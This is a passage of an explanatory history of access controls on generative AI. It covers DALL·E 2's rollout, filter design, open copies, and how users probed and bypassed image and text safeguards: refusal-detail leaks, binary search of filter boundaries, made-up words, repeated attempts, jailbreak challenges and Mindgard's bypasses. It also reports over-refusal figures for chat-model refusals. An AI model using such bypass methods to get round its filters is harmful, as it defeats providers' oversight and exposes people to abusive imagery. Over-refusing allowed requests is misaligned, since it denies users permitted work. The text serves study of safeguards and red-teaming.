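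Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, defended the Preview to Vox, arguing that a developer can't predict much of what happens in real use. He also said that some of OpenAI's researchers were keen to release the model because they saw others catching up.

### From 400 users to 1.5 million

OpenAI widened access in steps over the next six months. The figures below come from Jang's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) for May, and from OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) for July and *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) for September. SiliconANGLE (2022) reports that the waiting list ended on 28 September.

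| 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| April | about 400 trusted users | few enough images for people to review |
| 18 May | up to 1,000 more people each week | over 3 million images so far |
| 20 July | 1 million people from the waiting list, over several weeks | 15 free credits a month, then $15 for about 460 images |
| 28 September | anyone who signed up | over 1.5 million users, over 2 million images a day |
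| November | developers, through the API | |

The May announcement also contained the only misuse rates that OpenAI published during this expansion. OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations of its rules. Its reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of those, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* calculated that 450 of the first 3 million images broke the rules (0.05 percent of 3 million is 1,500, and 30 percent of that is 450). But the 0.05 percent rate applied only to images that users had downloaded or shared publicly, and OpenAI didn't disclose how many of the 3 million those were. The figure of 450 is therefore an upper limit on the violations that reviewers confirmed. It excludes violating images that users only viewed or saved with a screenshot, and any that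 the monitoring missed.

About 70 percent of the flags were false alarms, but the false positive rate among downloaded or shared images was below 0.035 percent, so the monitoring cannot have inconvenienced many honest users.

As use of DALL·E 2 grew, checking every image by hand would have required many more people. Three million images in about six weeks is roughly 70,000 a day. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each picture could check 5,760 in an eight-hour day, so about a dozen people could have looked at everything. At September's 2 million a day, it would have taken about 350 people. That is still far fewer than the 37,500 needed to read GPT-3's output in 2021, because a person can judge a picture at a glance.

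Cost was probably the larger obstacle to reviewing every image. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, five seconds of a reviewer's time costs about two cents, while OpenAI charged a little over three cents for an image and gave many away. Reviewing everything would have used up most of the revenue. OpenAI said it would combine automated and human monitoring, which at this scale must have meant that software selected most of what people looked at. If the flagging rate had stayed at its May level, the software would have flagged at most 1,000 images a day, which one reviewer could check in less than an hour and a half.

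This costs little, but it gives up the main advantage of having someone look at every picture, which is that a person can notice a kind of misuse nobody has thought of. A classifier finds only what its developers trained it to find. OpenAI had learned from GPT-3 to watch especially for unexpected kinds of misuse, yet it lost the ability to look for them by eye just as it began giving access to people it didn't know.

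The cap on users wasn't a very good way to limit the number of images either. If the Preview still had about 400 users in mid-May, they had made an average of about 7,500 images each.

The pace of the expansion is also hard to explain from what OpenAI published. At 1,000 people a week, admitting a million would have taken 19 years. Two months later, OpenAI began to invite a million within weeks, citing better filters as the reason. It may well have had internal measurements that justified the change, but the July and September announcements contain no error rates, so outsiders could not tell how much of the pace was due to safety and how much to competition.

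### What images needed that text had not

Much of the system for controlling DALL·E 2's use came from GPT-3: written rules, a waiting list, quotas, prompt filters, and suspension of offenders. As it had with GPT-3, OpenAI also banned whole categories of content when a filter couldn't separate out the harmful part. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the rules prohibited pictures of ballot boxes and protests, along with anything that might influence the political process. The ban would have applied to harmless uses as well as propaganda, including illustrations for a school textbook on elections.

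During the Preview, OpenAI asked users not to share photorealistic images with faces in them, and Jang believed this had worked. Such a request was reasonable for 400 acquaintances, but OpenAI could not rely on it with a million strangers. For the beta, it rejected uploaded pictures that contained realistic faces, blocked attempts to depict celebrities and politicians, and added techniques to keep the model from generating photorealistic faces of real people.

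The ban on uploads probably protected private individuals most. A filter can block a list of famous names, but no list could cover every private person, and the model couldn't produce a private person's likeness from a name anyway. Their face could enter the system only if somebody uploaded a photograph of them and asked DALL·E 2 to change the rest of the picture.

OpenAI also tried to keep the model from learning to draw graphic violence and sexual content. It had filtered GPT-3's training data only lightly. For DALL·E 2, it trained classifiers to recognise both kinds of image, starting from a few hundred positive and negative examples of each. People then labelled the images that the classifiers were likely to get wrong, and OpenAI retrained the classifiers. It set the final thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images, accepting many false alarms, because teaching a model something later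 is much easier than removing what it has learned. The filters removed about 5 percent of the data set, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

To test this, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with and without the filters. The filtered model produced less explicit material on request, but it was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men. The filters had cut captions containing "woman" by 14 percent and those containing "man" by 6 percent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might have biases of their own.

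The remedy was to make the surviving images of the depleted kinds count for more. Suppose a collection is half dogs and half cats, and a filter removes three quarters of the dogs but only half of the cats. One third of what remains is dogs, and counting each dog twice in training restores the balance. To do this for hundreds of millions of pictures, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set. If P is the estimated probability that it came from the unfiltered set, the image gets the weight

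P/(1−P)

so that an image with P = 0.8 counts four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1 percent of their original values.

The models that preceded DALL·E 2 also sometimes reproduced a training image exactly, so a user could have obtained someone's copyrighted or private image by typing its caption. OpenAI generated images for 50,000 captions from the training data and found a few hundred duplicates of training images. Nearly all were simple graphics, and every one had near-copies in the data, such as the same clock face showing different hours.

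Comparing every pair of images to find near-copies would have been very slow, so OpenAI sorted the images into clusters of similar ones and compared only within clusters. In a test, this found 85 percent of the duplicate pairs, and 97 percent when OpenAI repeated it with five different clusterings. OpenAI deleted almost a quarter of the data. A model trained on the rest reproduced no training images when given the same 50,000 captions, and human judges slightly preferred its pictures. The captions were used unchanged, however, and a determined attacker would try other prompts and many more samples.

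OpenAI made some changes between the user and the model. In July, it changed how the system handled prompts that mentioned a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that, in an internal evaluation, users were twelve times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Users soon worked out how the change operated. OpenAI also screened images before delivering them, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes further layers of this kind that it added later.

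The filters seem to have held up well for their time. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that they knew of no clear case in which anyone had got particularly offensive content out of DALL·E 2. They had seen Reddit users complain that crafty requests such as "transparent swimsuit" led only to bans. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that researchers did later get some sexual content past the safeguards, but that there was still no evidence that anyone had used DALL·E 2 to make intimate fakes of real people on any scale. Only OpenAI has the logs that could settle the matter, but victims, journalists and police would probably have noticed widespread use.

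### Copies that needed no queries

As the waiting list for DALL·E 2 grew, a free imitation called DALL·E mini spread online. Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022) dates its sudden popularity to June, when few people could use DALL·E 2, and an NPR report carried by LAist also links its popularity to the waiting list. The developer of DALL·E mini had no tie to OpenAI and soon renamed it Craiyon to avoid confusion. Its pictures were much cruder than DALL·E 2's, but anyone could make them without waiting for access.

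Craiyon and the more capable model that followed in August were built from published research and public data, not through extraction. Their developers never had to collect a provider's outputs, so no quota, filter or account ban could have stopped them.

OpenAI had contributed a good deal of that research. DALL·E 2 is built around CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers so that a picture and its matching caption get similar lists. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes how the parts fit together. For a caption y, a first model generates a list z that a suitable picture might have, and a second one, a diffusion model, generates the picture x from that list:

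p(x | y) = p(x | z, y) · p(z | y)

The diffusion model produces a 64 by 64 pixel image, which further networks enlarge. OpenAI's paper gives the architecture and training settings of the models used in its experiments. OpenAI had open-sourced CLIP in January 2021.

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* notes in an appendix that the production version of DALL·E 2 differed from the model in the paper. It had a modified architecture, was trained for longer on a larger data set, and included changes to meet safety requirements and prevent memorisation. A rival who followed the paper would therefore get a model like DALL·E 2, but without the filtered data. The prompt filter, the output filter and the rules about faces were part of OpenAI's service, so the rival would have had to choose to build their own.

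Stability AI, a young company, announced in August that it would release the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. It planned to let people download them from Hugging Face on 22 August if they gave an email address and a reason and were approved, but somebody leaked the weights a few days earlier. The release included a classifier to screen out unsafe images, but users could switch it off, and according to Casper and colleagues it didn't work well. Less than five months after DALL·E 2 was announced, people could run a comparable model on their own computers.

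Casper and colleagues call Stable Diffusion a copy of DALL·E 2 and report that Stability AI confirmed DALL·E 2 was a principal inspiration. Calling it a copy is accurate about what the model could do but misleading about how it worked. Stable Diffusion uses latent diffusion, which removes noise from a compressed version of the picture. Robin Rombach and colleagues had published that method in December 2021, four months before DALL·E 2 appeared, and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 paper cites it. Stability AI trained the model on a public index of captioned web images. The model processes prompts with CLIP's text network, which OpenAI had already released.

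Copies of GPT-3 took longer to appear, about two years compared with four months for DALL·E 2. EleutherAI's GPT-J came out a year after OpenAI opened the API, with 6 billion weights to GPT-3's 175 billion. Meta released its full-size OPT in May 2022, but only to researchers. In July 2022, a large international group of researchers released BLOOM, whose 176 billion weights anyone could download, though it wasn't necessarily as good as GPT-3.

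The size of the models explains much of this. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 or BLOOM takes up about 350 gigabytes, more than several specialised processors can hold together. Stable Diffusion has about a billion weights, or 2 gigabytes, and runs on a gaming computer. Even with an open copy of GPT-3, most would-be abusers therefore still depended on somebody else's service, where a provider could watch them, whereas they could run an open image model themselves. Users could also adapt Stable Diffusion cheaply, and within weeks they had tools that taught it to draw a particular person from three to five photographs.

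### What keeping the weights achieved

Casper and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's access limits had foreseeably failed. In their view, publishing a model's training details defeats every other effort to restrict access, because a technology is only as restricted as its most open version. From late August, people who downloaded Stable Diffusion could generate images without accepting OpenAI's terms, following its rules on faces or passing its filters. They quickly used it to make pornography, and Reddit banned several forums devoted to such images under its rules against non-consensual intimate media.

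They also criticised OpenAI for barely mentioning imitators in its system card. This is a little unfair, since Mishkin and colleagues warned, in a passage Vox quotes, that even if the Preview did no direct harm, its demonstration of the technology could lead others to invest more in it. But none of the access rules addressed this problem.

Casper and colleagues treat three decisions as one: showing publicly what DALL·E 2 could do, publishing how it worked, and withholding its weights. Most of what they object to follows from the first two. If OpenAI had also released the weights in April, people could have begun making intimate fakes then, using a model OpenAI had already paid to train. Withholding the weights delayed such fakes by four months and largely prevented people from making them with OpenAI's own model.

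Keeping the method secret too would probably not have helped much for images. Latent diffusion was already public, and in May Google described Imagen, a simpler design built around the text encoder of a large language model. Casper and colleagues point out that knowing something can be done makes it easier to raise money for a copy. On that view, OpenAI would also have had to hide the pictures, which a company can't do with a product it means to sell.

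Whether the delay was useful also depends on what people did with it. Casper and colleagues accept that open image generators were probably inevitable, but they value delay because it gives regulators and safety researchers time to catch up. In these four months OpenAI improved its filters, which helped its own service but did little for the people who would soon appear in fake pictures. Police had been telling victims of earlier fakes to go offline, and one summer was too short to change the law or train the police. The two years gained with GPT-3 were more valuable, because OpenAI used them to learn what misuse looked like while most of the misusers were still using its servers.

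Some people will not count the open release as a loss, because it gave artists a free tool they could adapt to their own work and let developers build versions for languages that no provider served. Casper and colleagues saw no basic social benefit in general image generators beyond entertainment, which seems too dismissive given that OpenAI's users were already planning children's books, film storyboards and game characters. Some commenters on their essay doubted that the first version of Stable Diffusion made it easier to create fakes than pasting a head onto another photograph did. That objection soon weakened as tools appeared for training the model on a few pictures of one person.

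A company that keeps a model's weights to itself can still withdraw the model, even after others have imitated it. OpenAI's developer page for the model, *DALL·E 2*, now lists it as shut down and recommends a successor, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. Stability AI can't withdraw the files that people downloaded in August 2022. But being able to withdraw one of the two models makes no difference to a person shown in a fake picture.

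OpenAI removed DALL·E 2's waiting list five weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, crediting improvements to its safety systems. By then, anyone with a gaming computer could use Stable Diffusion to generate whatever images they liked.

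## 2022 to 2026: users probe image services

People kept using hosted image services after Stable Diffusion gave them an alternative. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the company's image models were producing more than 3 billion pictures a week in September 2026. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that the company's count had reached 4 billion by November. Some users are more interested in learning which pictures the service refuses to make, and why, than in the pictures themselves.

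### What an answer gives away

Someone probing an image service learns something whether it refuses a request, returns a picture that differs from the request, or returns the picture as requested.

A refusal without details shows only that some filter blocked the request. An API often adds details because developers need them to fix their programs. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer posted an error message that named the category of the violation ("sexual") and the stage at which the service blocked the request ("output"). The prompt had therefore passed the earlier checks, and the model had generated something that the output filter rejected. An honest developer can infer from such a message that the prompt may be fine and try again, but a prober can also use it to learn that only the last filter remains to be bypassed. The developer also noted that a customer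 who requests several images may get fewer, with no reason given. If a filter removed the missing images, the prompt is close to the limit of what that filter allows.

XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compared two image generators on a set of risky prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro tended to modify the prompt and draw something milder, and 52 percent of its results were safe. ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 either blocked a request outright or, when its filters failed, often produced something highly toxic, and 40 percent of its results were safe. A prober can easily tell whether Seedream blocked a request, but can't be sure whether a milder picture from Nano Banana Pro means that the service softened the request or that the model misunderstood it.

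A delivered picture is the most useful answer, since it shows that the request passed every filter at least once.

When a filter clearly passes or blocks each request, a prober can find its boundary in a few tests. Suppose a prober has 1,024 versions of a request, ordered from harmless to plainly forbidden, and the filter blocks everything past some point in that order. Testing the middle version shows which half contains that point, and repeatedly halving the remaining range locates it in ten tests. Real filters are less orderly, and an image model draws a new picture each time, so the same prompt can pass once and fail a minute later. The prober then has to repeat each test, but this still takes little effort.

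A provider can reveal less by sending the same message for every refusal and delaying early refusals so that their timing doesn't show the stage at which it refused a request. It can't hide whether it delivered the picture, because the customer is paying for it. Vaguer refusals also make the service worse for honest customers, who no longer know what to change.

### Nonsense words for birds

The best-known early discoveries were harmless. When a prompt called for writing, DALL·E 2 usually drew gibberish. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) studied this gibberish using only queries. They requested an image of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, then entered the nonsense words from the image as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They concluded that the model seemed to have a hidden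 vocabulary, and warned that such words might get forbidden requests past a prompt filter.

They acknowledged that the results were inconsistent. A third phrase, which they took to mean bugs, produced bugs in only about half of the images. Much of the gibberish produced random images when they used it as a prompt, and finding a reliable phrase took a lot of experimenting. Other researchers soon disputed the claim. Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand* quotes Benjamin Hilton, who found that adding "3D render" to the bug phrase produced sea creatures and rocks. His best guess was that the phrases only seemed to have meanings by chance.

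Aaron Snoswell pointed out in The Conversation that DALL·E 2 generates an image for any string of letters and can't flag one as unintelligible. A person who picks from many results will find some that seem to fit. Few people could check this, because OpenAI was still admitting users in small groups.

The bird phrase has a likely explanation. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, looked at how CLIP, the network that processes DALL·E 2's prompts, splits the phrase into tokens. The phrase shares some tokens with the beginnings of Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two families of birds. On this account the model was responding to pieces of words from captions it was trained on, not using a language of its own, and Millière thought that talk of a hidden vocabulary "may be misleading". The explanation is incomplete, since Snoswell reports that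 deleting single letters from the gibberish changed the pictures in specific ways. Millière could offer it only because OpenAI had published CLIP, as Daras and Dimakis's queries had shown how DALL·E 2 responded to nonsense words but not the cause.

### Words on a sign

Users learned more about the change OpenAI made in July 2022 to diversify the people in DALL·E 2's pictures when a prompt gave no race or gender. OpenAI said only that the change worked "at the system level". Richard Zhang of Adobe Research then gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". According to a report in the AI Incident Database, it drew a Black woman holding a sign with the word "BLACK". A pixel-art version of the prompt produced a sign with the word "FEMALE", and a stick-figure version produced the caption "BLACK MALE".

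Many users inferred that OpenAI was adding words to the end of prompts. An added word would normally affect only how the person looked, but when the prompt ended in an unfinished sentence, the word became the text on the sign. A few pictures are weak evidence, and DALL·E 2 often drew stray words. However, the words on these signs described exactly the attributes that OpenAI had said it was diversifying, which would be very unlikely by chance.

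The system card for OpenAI's next model, DALL·E 3, made the inference more plausible. Published in October 2023, it states that ChatGPT rewrites users' prompts, and that OpenAI had tuned the rewriting to specify more diverse people where the user had left this open. Early versions sometimes went too far, adding people to scenes or giving human features to things that weren't human.

### Filters in layers

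Prompt rewriting, which removed the names of public figures, was one of several safeguards in DALL·E 3. ChatGPT could also refuse to write a prompt, classifiers checked the conversation, and blocklists caught particular words. Other classifiers checked the finished image.

OpenAI had found in testing that filtering prompts alone was not enough. In a trial with more than 100,000 requests, about 3,500 images contained public figures, and the model occasionally drew a public figure whom the prompt had not named. Testers also found that harmless words could describe a forbidden picture.

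The filter on finished pictures also had weaknesses. OpenAI's first classifier for sexual content caught only 1 of 64 difficult images, many of which were offensive only in a small area. To improve it, OpenAI made training images by replacing a fifth of each harmless picture with a piece of an offensive one. It also made copies with a harmless piece pasted in the same place, so that the classifier would learn to detect the offensive content rather than the pasting. After this and other changes, the classifier caught 50 of the 64. On another test set, its false positive rate fell from 22.3 to 10.4 percent.

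If this classifier flagged a picture, the service could run the prompt again and steer the diffusion process away from whatever had triggered the flag. The user saw a picture instead of a refusal, so a prober learned very little.

According to the system card, testers used both ChatGPT and the API, which in some cases had different safeguards and could give different results. OpenAI's examples all came from ChatGPT. A company that builds a product on the API therefore can't assume that it has the protection described for ChatGPT, and a prober who fails on one route can try the other. The API isn't always the weaker route. The developer who started *API Issue* complained that the API refused requests that ChatGPT always fulfilled, even on the "low" moderation setting. One possible reason is that ChatGPT rewrites a clumsy prompt before it reaches the filters. But the complaint is one customer's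 account, and OpenAI doesn't confirm the difference there.

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into GPT-4o, its main chat model at the time. The new generator built a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text, instead of using diffusion. It could also alter photographs that users uploaded. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a looser rule that allowed images of public figures unless they were minors or had opted out.

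As safeguards, the chat model could refuse requests, and the system could block prompts or finished images. To help block images, OpenAI had trained a model to reason about its content rules. OpenAI hired outside testers to attack the system, turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test, and ran the same measurements on two other sets of prompts. The table gives scores in pairs, with 1 as a perfect score. The first score measures how well the system avoided unsafe output, and the second measures how well it avoided over-refusal, which means refusing requests that the rules allow.

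| Test data | Prompt and output blocking only | With chat-model refusals as well |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations by human testers | 0.955 / 0.941 | 0.971 / 0.856 |
| Synthetic attack conversations | 0.969 / 0.899 | 0.975 / 0.830 |
| Prompts reflecting real use | 0.929 / 0.996 | 0.932 / 0.993 |

In the human testers' conversations, letting the chat model refuse requests reduced unsafe results per thousand from 45 to 29 but raised wrongful refusals from 59 to 144. Wrongful refusal was worst for violent, abusive or hateful images, where the system with chat refusals turned down one in five allowed requests.

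In the last row, the chat model's refusals hardly changed either score, so ordinary users would barely have noticed them. That row also has the highest share of unsafe results, about 7 percent. The prompts were meant to reflect real use, but OpenAI chose them to cover its safety categories, so the figure does not measure the share of all ChatGPT images that broke the rules.

OpenAI also had to stop people from editing photographs of children. In a test, its classifier recognised 97 percent of realistic pictures of children, but a fifth of the pictures it labelled as children did not show children. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so the service might refuse to edit a young-looking adult's own photograph.

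OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) shows how much prompt checks and image checks each contribute. OpenAI sent the model 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images, let it generate a picture for each, and then tested which checks would have blocked the violations. A grading model judged 685 pictures to be violations. The image checks caught 598 of these and the prompt checks caught 529. Together they caught 658 and missed 27.

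If the two layers had failed independently, about 20 pictures would have passed both. The actual number was 27, only a little higher, so the prompt checks caught many of the pictures that the image checks would have let through.

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons about a request before drawing and often turns a forbidden request into an acceptable one. In this mode, 6.7 percent of its pictures were violations, compared with 22 percent in the ordinary mode. The filters caught a smaller share of those violations, 87.5 percent instead of 96.1 percent, perhaps because thinking mode had already eliminated the ones that were easiest to catch. As a result, unsafe pictures got through at almost the same rate, in 0.8 percent of attempts in thinking mode and 0.9 percent in the ordinary mode.

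By September 2026 the safeguards also analysed an uploaded picture together with the requested change, since either can be harmless alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that two new models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, let through 1.09 and 1.41 percent of adversarial prompts, compared with 1.64 percent for Images 2.0 on the same test. OpenAI notes that none of these differences is statistically significant. Images 2.0 had scored better in its own card, presumably because the prompts were different, so scores from different cards are not comparable. OpenAI's index of these documents, *Deployment safety*, already lists a card for Images 2.6, which came out by early November.

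### Fifty attempts

A filter that stops 95.5 percent of attacks sounds strong, but a prober can try again. Suppose each attempt fails with probability 0.955, the addendum's score for prompt and output blocking on the human testers' conversations, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is then

1 − 0.955⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90

With chat refusals as well, the same calculation gives 77 percent. At the 1.09 percent rate reported for Images 2.5, it gives 42 percent, and the prober would need about 210 attempts to reach 90 percent.

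The 90 percent figure assumes that attempts are independent, which is a fairly bad assumption. If a filter always recognises a certain kind of picture, someone who asks for it fifty times will fail every time. In the extreme case where 4.5 percent of requests always get through and the rest never do, repeating a request achieves nothing. However, a prober who learns from each refusal should do better on the fortieth attempt than on the first, which the formula also leaves out. The figure illustrates how small failure rates accumulate, but it doesn't predict what a real prober would achieve.

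This explains why providers watch accounts over time instead of judging each request alone. If the service in the example suspends an account after five blocked attempts, the chance of success on that account falls from 90 to 21 percent. Using ten accounts raises the chance back to 90 percent, which is one reason people buy stolen accounts.

Such a strict rule would also hurt honest users. Suppose an illustrator of war novels makes only allowed requests, but they resemble the testers' conversations, where blocking alone wrongly refused 5.9 percent. If these errors are independent, she has about a one in six chance of at least five wrongful refusals in her first 50 requests. Someone whose requests resemble the addendum's real-use prompts would almost never have that many. A provider therefore needs to consider what an account requested as well as how often the filters blocked it. For biological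 misuse, OpenAI's April card describes automated systems and human reviewers working together, with suspension in some cases where they find a continuing pattern.

People can review only a tiny fraction of the images. At five seconds each, reviewing all 4 billion images a week would take almost 100,000 reviewers, compared with about a dozen in the spring of 2022.

Quick repair is important because successful prompts spread. The calculation treats each prober as starting from nothing, but someone who finds a gap can post the prompt, and everyone who reads the post can succeed on the first attempt. B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026), for example, reports that researchers at Mindgard, a British security company, got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and graphically violent pictures by slightly changing a popular joke prompt. If a thousand people a day copy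 such a prompt, each day of delay does more harm than all the failed attempts that led to the prompt.

### The same problem in text

Providers of language models face the same problem, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tested a defence at some length. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues describe how they wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had a language model generate many examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

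In the first test, 183 people spent over 3,000 hours trying to find a single method that would get full answers to ten forbidden questions, mostly for the chance of a cash reward. Nobody succeeded, but the version they tested refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more lenient version and tested it on 10,000 synthetic attacks, which succeeded 86 percent of the time against the unprotected model and 4.4 percent of the time against the protected one. The protected model's refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher. The two results are often quoted together, although they come from different versions.

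For about a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get a protected model to answer eight levels of questions on chemical weapons. Four people passed all eight, one of them with a single method that worked on every level. In January 2026, Anthropic published a successor to that protection. It evaluates each answer together with the question, and uses a check that needs little compute to decide which exchanges need a more intensive one. Anthropic reported that the new system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic.

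The 4.4 percent success rate is close to the 4.5 percent in OpenAI's image test, so at least one of 50 independent attempts would again succeed about nine times in ten. But an attacker who wants to build a weapon needs correct answers to a long series of questions. At 4.4 percent, getting ten would take about 230 attempts on average, which gives the provider many chances to notice the account. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate needs only one picture, so an image provider has less time to catch them.

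### Inviting the probers

Since people will probe a service anyway, its provider can try to learn what they find. One way is to hire a red team, a group of testers who attack the system with permission. The testers for GPT-4o's image generator came from OpenAI's own network and from Scale AI, a contractor. OpenAI turned their conversations into an automatic test, which let it check later safeguards against the same attacks. This approach is limited because the provider chooses the testers and the topics, and a fixed set of old attacks can't show how a new filter will handle new ones. OpenAI says the same about the test of Images 2.5.

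A bounty, which is a reward for reporting a flaw, reaches people the provider would not have thought to hire. It also gives people who find a flaw a better option than posting it for attention. But an open bounty can't cover sexual images of children, the category that image providers most want to block, because creating them is a crime in many countries, even to prove that a filter fails.

An independent researcher who sends 3,000 adversarial prompts looks just like an attacker in the logs, and a provider that enforces its rules will suspend her. An access programme can register her account in advance. It could also let her run the same prompts with the filters on and off, which ordinary customers cannot do.

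Without such arrangements, outsiders depend on the provider choosing to answer. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes an earlier failure that allowed sexualised images of real people. Mindgard found it on 1 January 2026, told OpenAI on 28 January and published on 19 February. It reported the violent pictures in May. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI had apparently not replied by the time Mindgard published in June, though it did answer the BBC. B2B News reported that OpenAI said it had acted on the findings. If both accounts are right, OpenAI answered the press after leaving a private report unanswered, which encourages the next finder to go to the press first.

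Undocumented filters also make outside research less reliable. Someone who measured stereotypes in August 2022 by asking DALL·E 2 for a hundred pictures of firefighters was measuring the model together with whatever OpenAI did to the prompt. If OpenAI changed its technique in September, the results would change even though the model had not. When a picture comes out wrong, ordinary users also can't tell whether their prompt was poor or the service replaced it.

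Publishing a filter's word lists and exact thresholds would make it easier to evade, so providers have a reason to keep those secret. They have much less reason to hide that a filter exists, since users can often discover this within days, as they did with the signs. A provider could withhold the lists and thresholds but disclose which categories it blocks, whether it rewrites prompts, how the API differs from the chat product and how often its filters make mistakes.

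OpenAI's cards provide some of this, but they have become less informative about mistaken refusals. The 2025 addendum reported the chat model's over-refusal alongside unsafe output, so readers could weigh one against the other. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give detailed figures for unsafe pictures, which a provider can always improve by refusing more requests, but none for over-refusal.

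## 2023 to 2024: what queries recover from a served model

People who probed image services mostly wanted to know what the filters would let through, but queries can also recover parts of the model itself. In 2023 and 2024, researchers used queries to copy a served model's behaviour, calculate some of its weights and retrieve some of its training data. Newer models have since replaced the ones they studied, but later work has followed up most of the results.

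### A copy for less than $600

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford presented *Alpaca*, a cheap imitation of one of OpenAI's language models. They started from LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta had just made available for non-commercial use. LLaMA had learned to continue text, not to follow instructions. To teach it to follow them, they showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003 some of 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had that model write more. This gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. Training LLaMA on the examples took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

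Five students from the group then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and OpenAI's model won 89. The result surprised the group, which warned that its test was small. It also noticed that Alpaca made up facts more often than OpenAI's model, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The group limited Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models. The group later closed the public demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

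The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, saw Alpaca's low price as a threat to companies like OpenAI. Other imitations soon followed, including Vicuna, whose developers claimed 90 percent of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Many people in the industry concluded that companies that kept their weights private would soon have no advantage over those that gave theirs away. If they were right, structured access would also have failed at its purpose, because anyone with $600 could have had a copy free of the provider's controls.

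### Copying the style

Eric Wallace, who had copied commercial translation services in 2020, helped test this belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). The team trained models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion weights to imitate ChatGPT, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of its output.

The researchers used two datasets. The broad one had about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing website, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. All of it was free to download, so they could collect it without querying OpenAI, and a limit on queries would not have prevented them. The narrow one had 6,000 short factual questions with answers, which they generated with ChatGPT to resemble Natural Questions, a standard test of factual knowledge.

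About 70 people compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They rated roughly 70 percent of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The imitations did much worse on tests with known right answers. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly.

| Model | Before imitation | After the broad data | After the narrow data |
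|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | | |

Training the student models to imitate ChatGPT broadly made them worse at factual questions and didn't improve their scores on tests of coding or general knowledge. Training on 6,000 examples aimed at factual questions closed almost two thirds of the larger student's gap with ChatGPT on those questions. This fits the earlier experiments, in which copying worked well on services that did a single job.

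The raters were probably responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13 percent of the time, the imitation trained on 150 million tokens 81 percent, and ChatGPT, when asked again, 83 percent. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 percent for LLaMA to 98 percent for the imitation. In one example, the imitation's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was wrong throughout. The raters had little time and no special knowledge, so they could easily miss such errors.

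Gudibande and colleagues think that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on a small set of answers mostly teaches it how to present that knowledge. Fine-tuning on answers that go beyond its knowledge may even teach it to guess. In their experiments, starting from a larger model helped much more than adding imitation data. The imitation models also learned to decline toxic requests as ChatGPT does, so someone who copies a model to get a polite assistant also reproduces part of the provider's safety training.

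The experiment showed that this much data couldn't give these students ChatGPT's abilities, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title. The largest student had 13 billion weights, and the researchers trained the students only in the simplest way, to reproduce the teacher's text. They said reinforcement learning and more carefully chosen queries might work better. Copiers with stronger students and far more queries later transferred real abilities.

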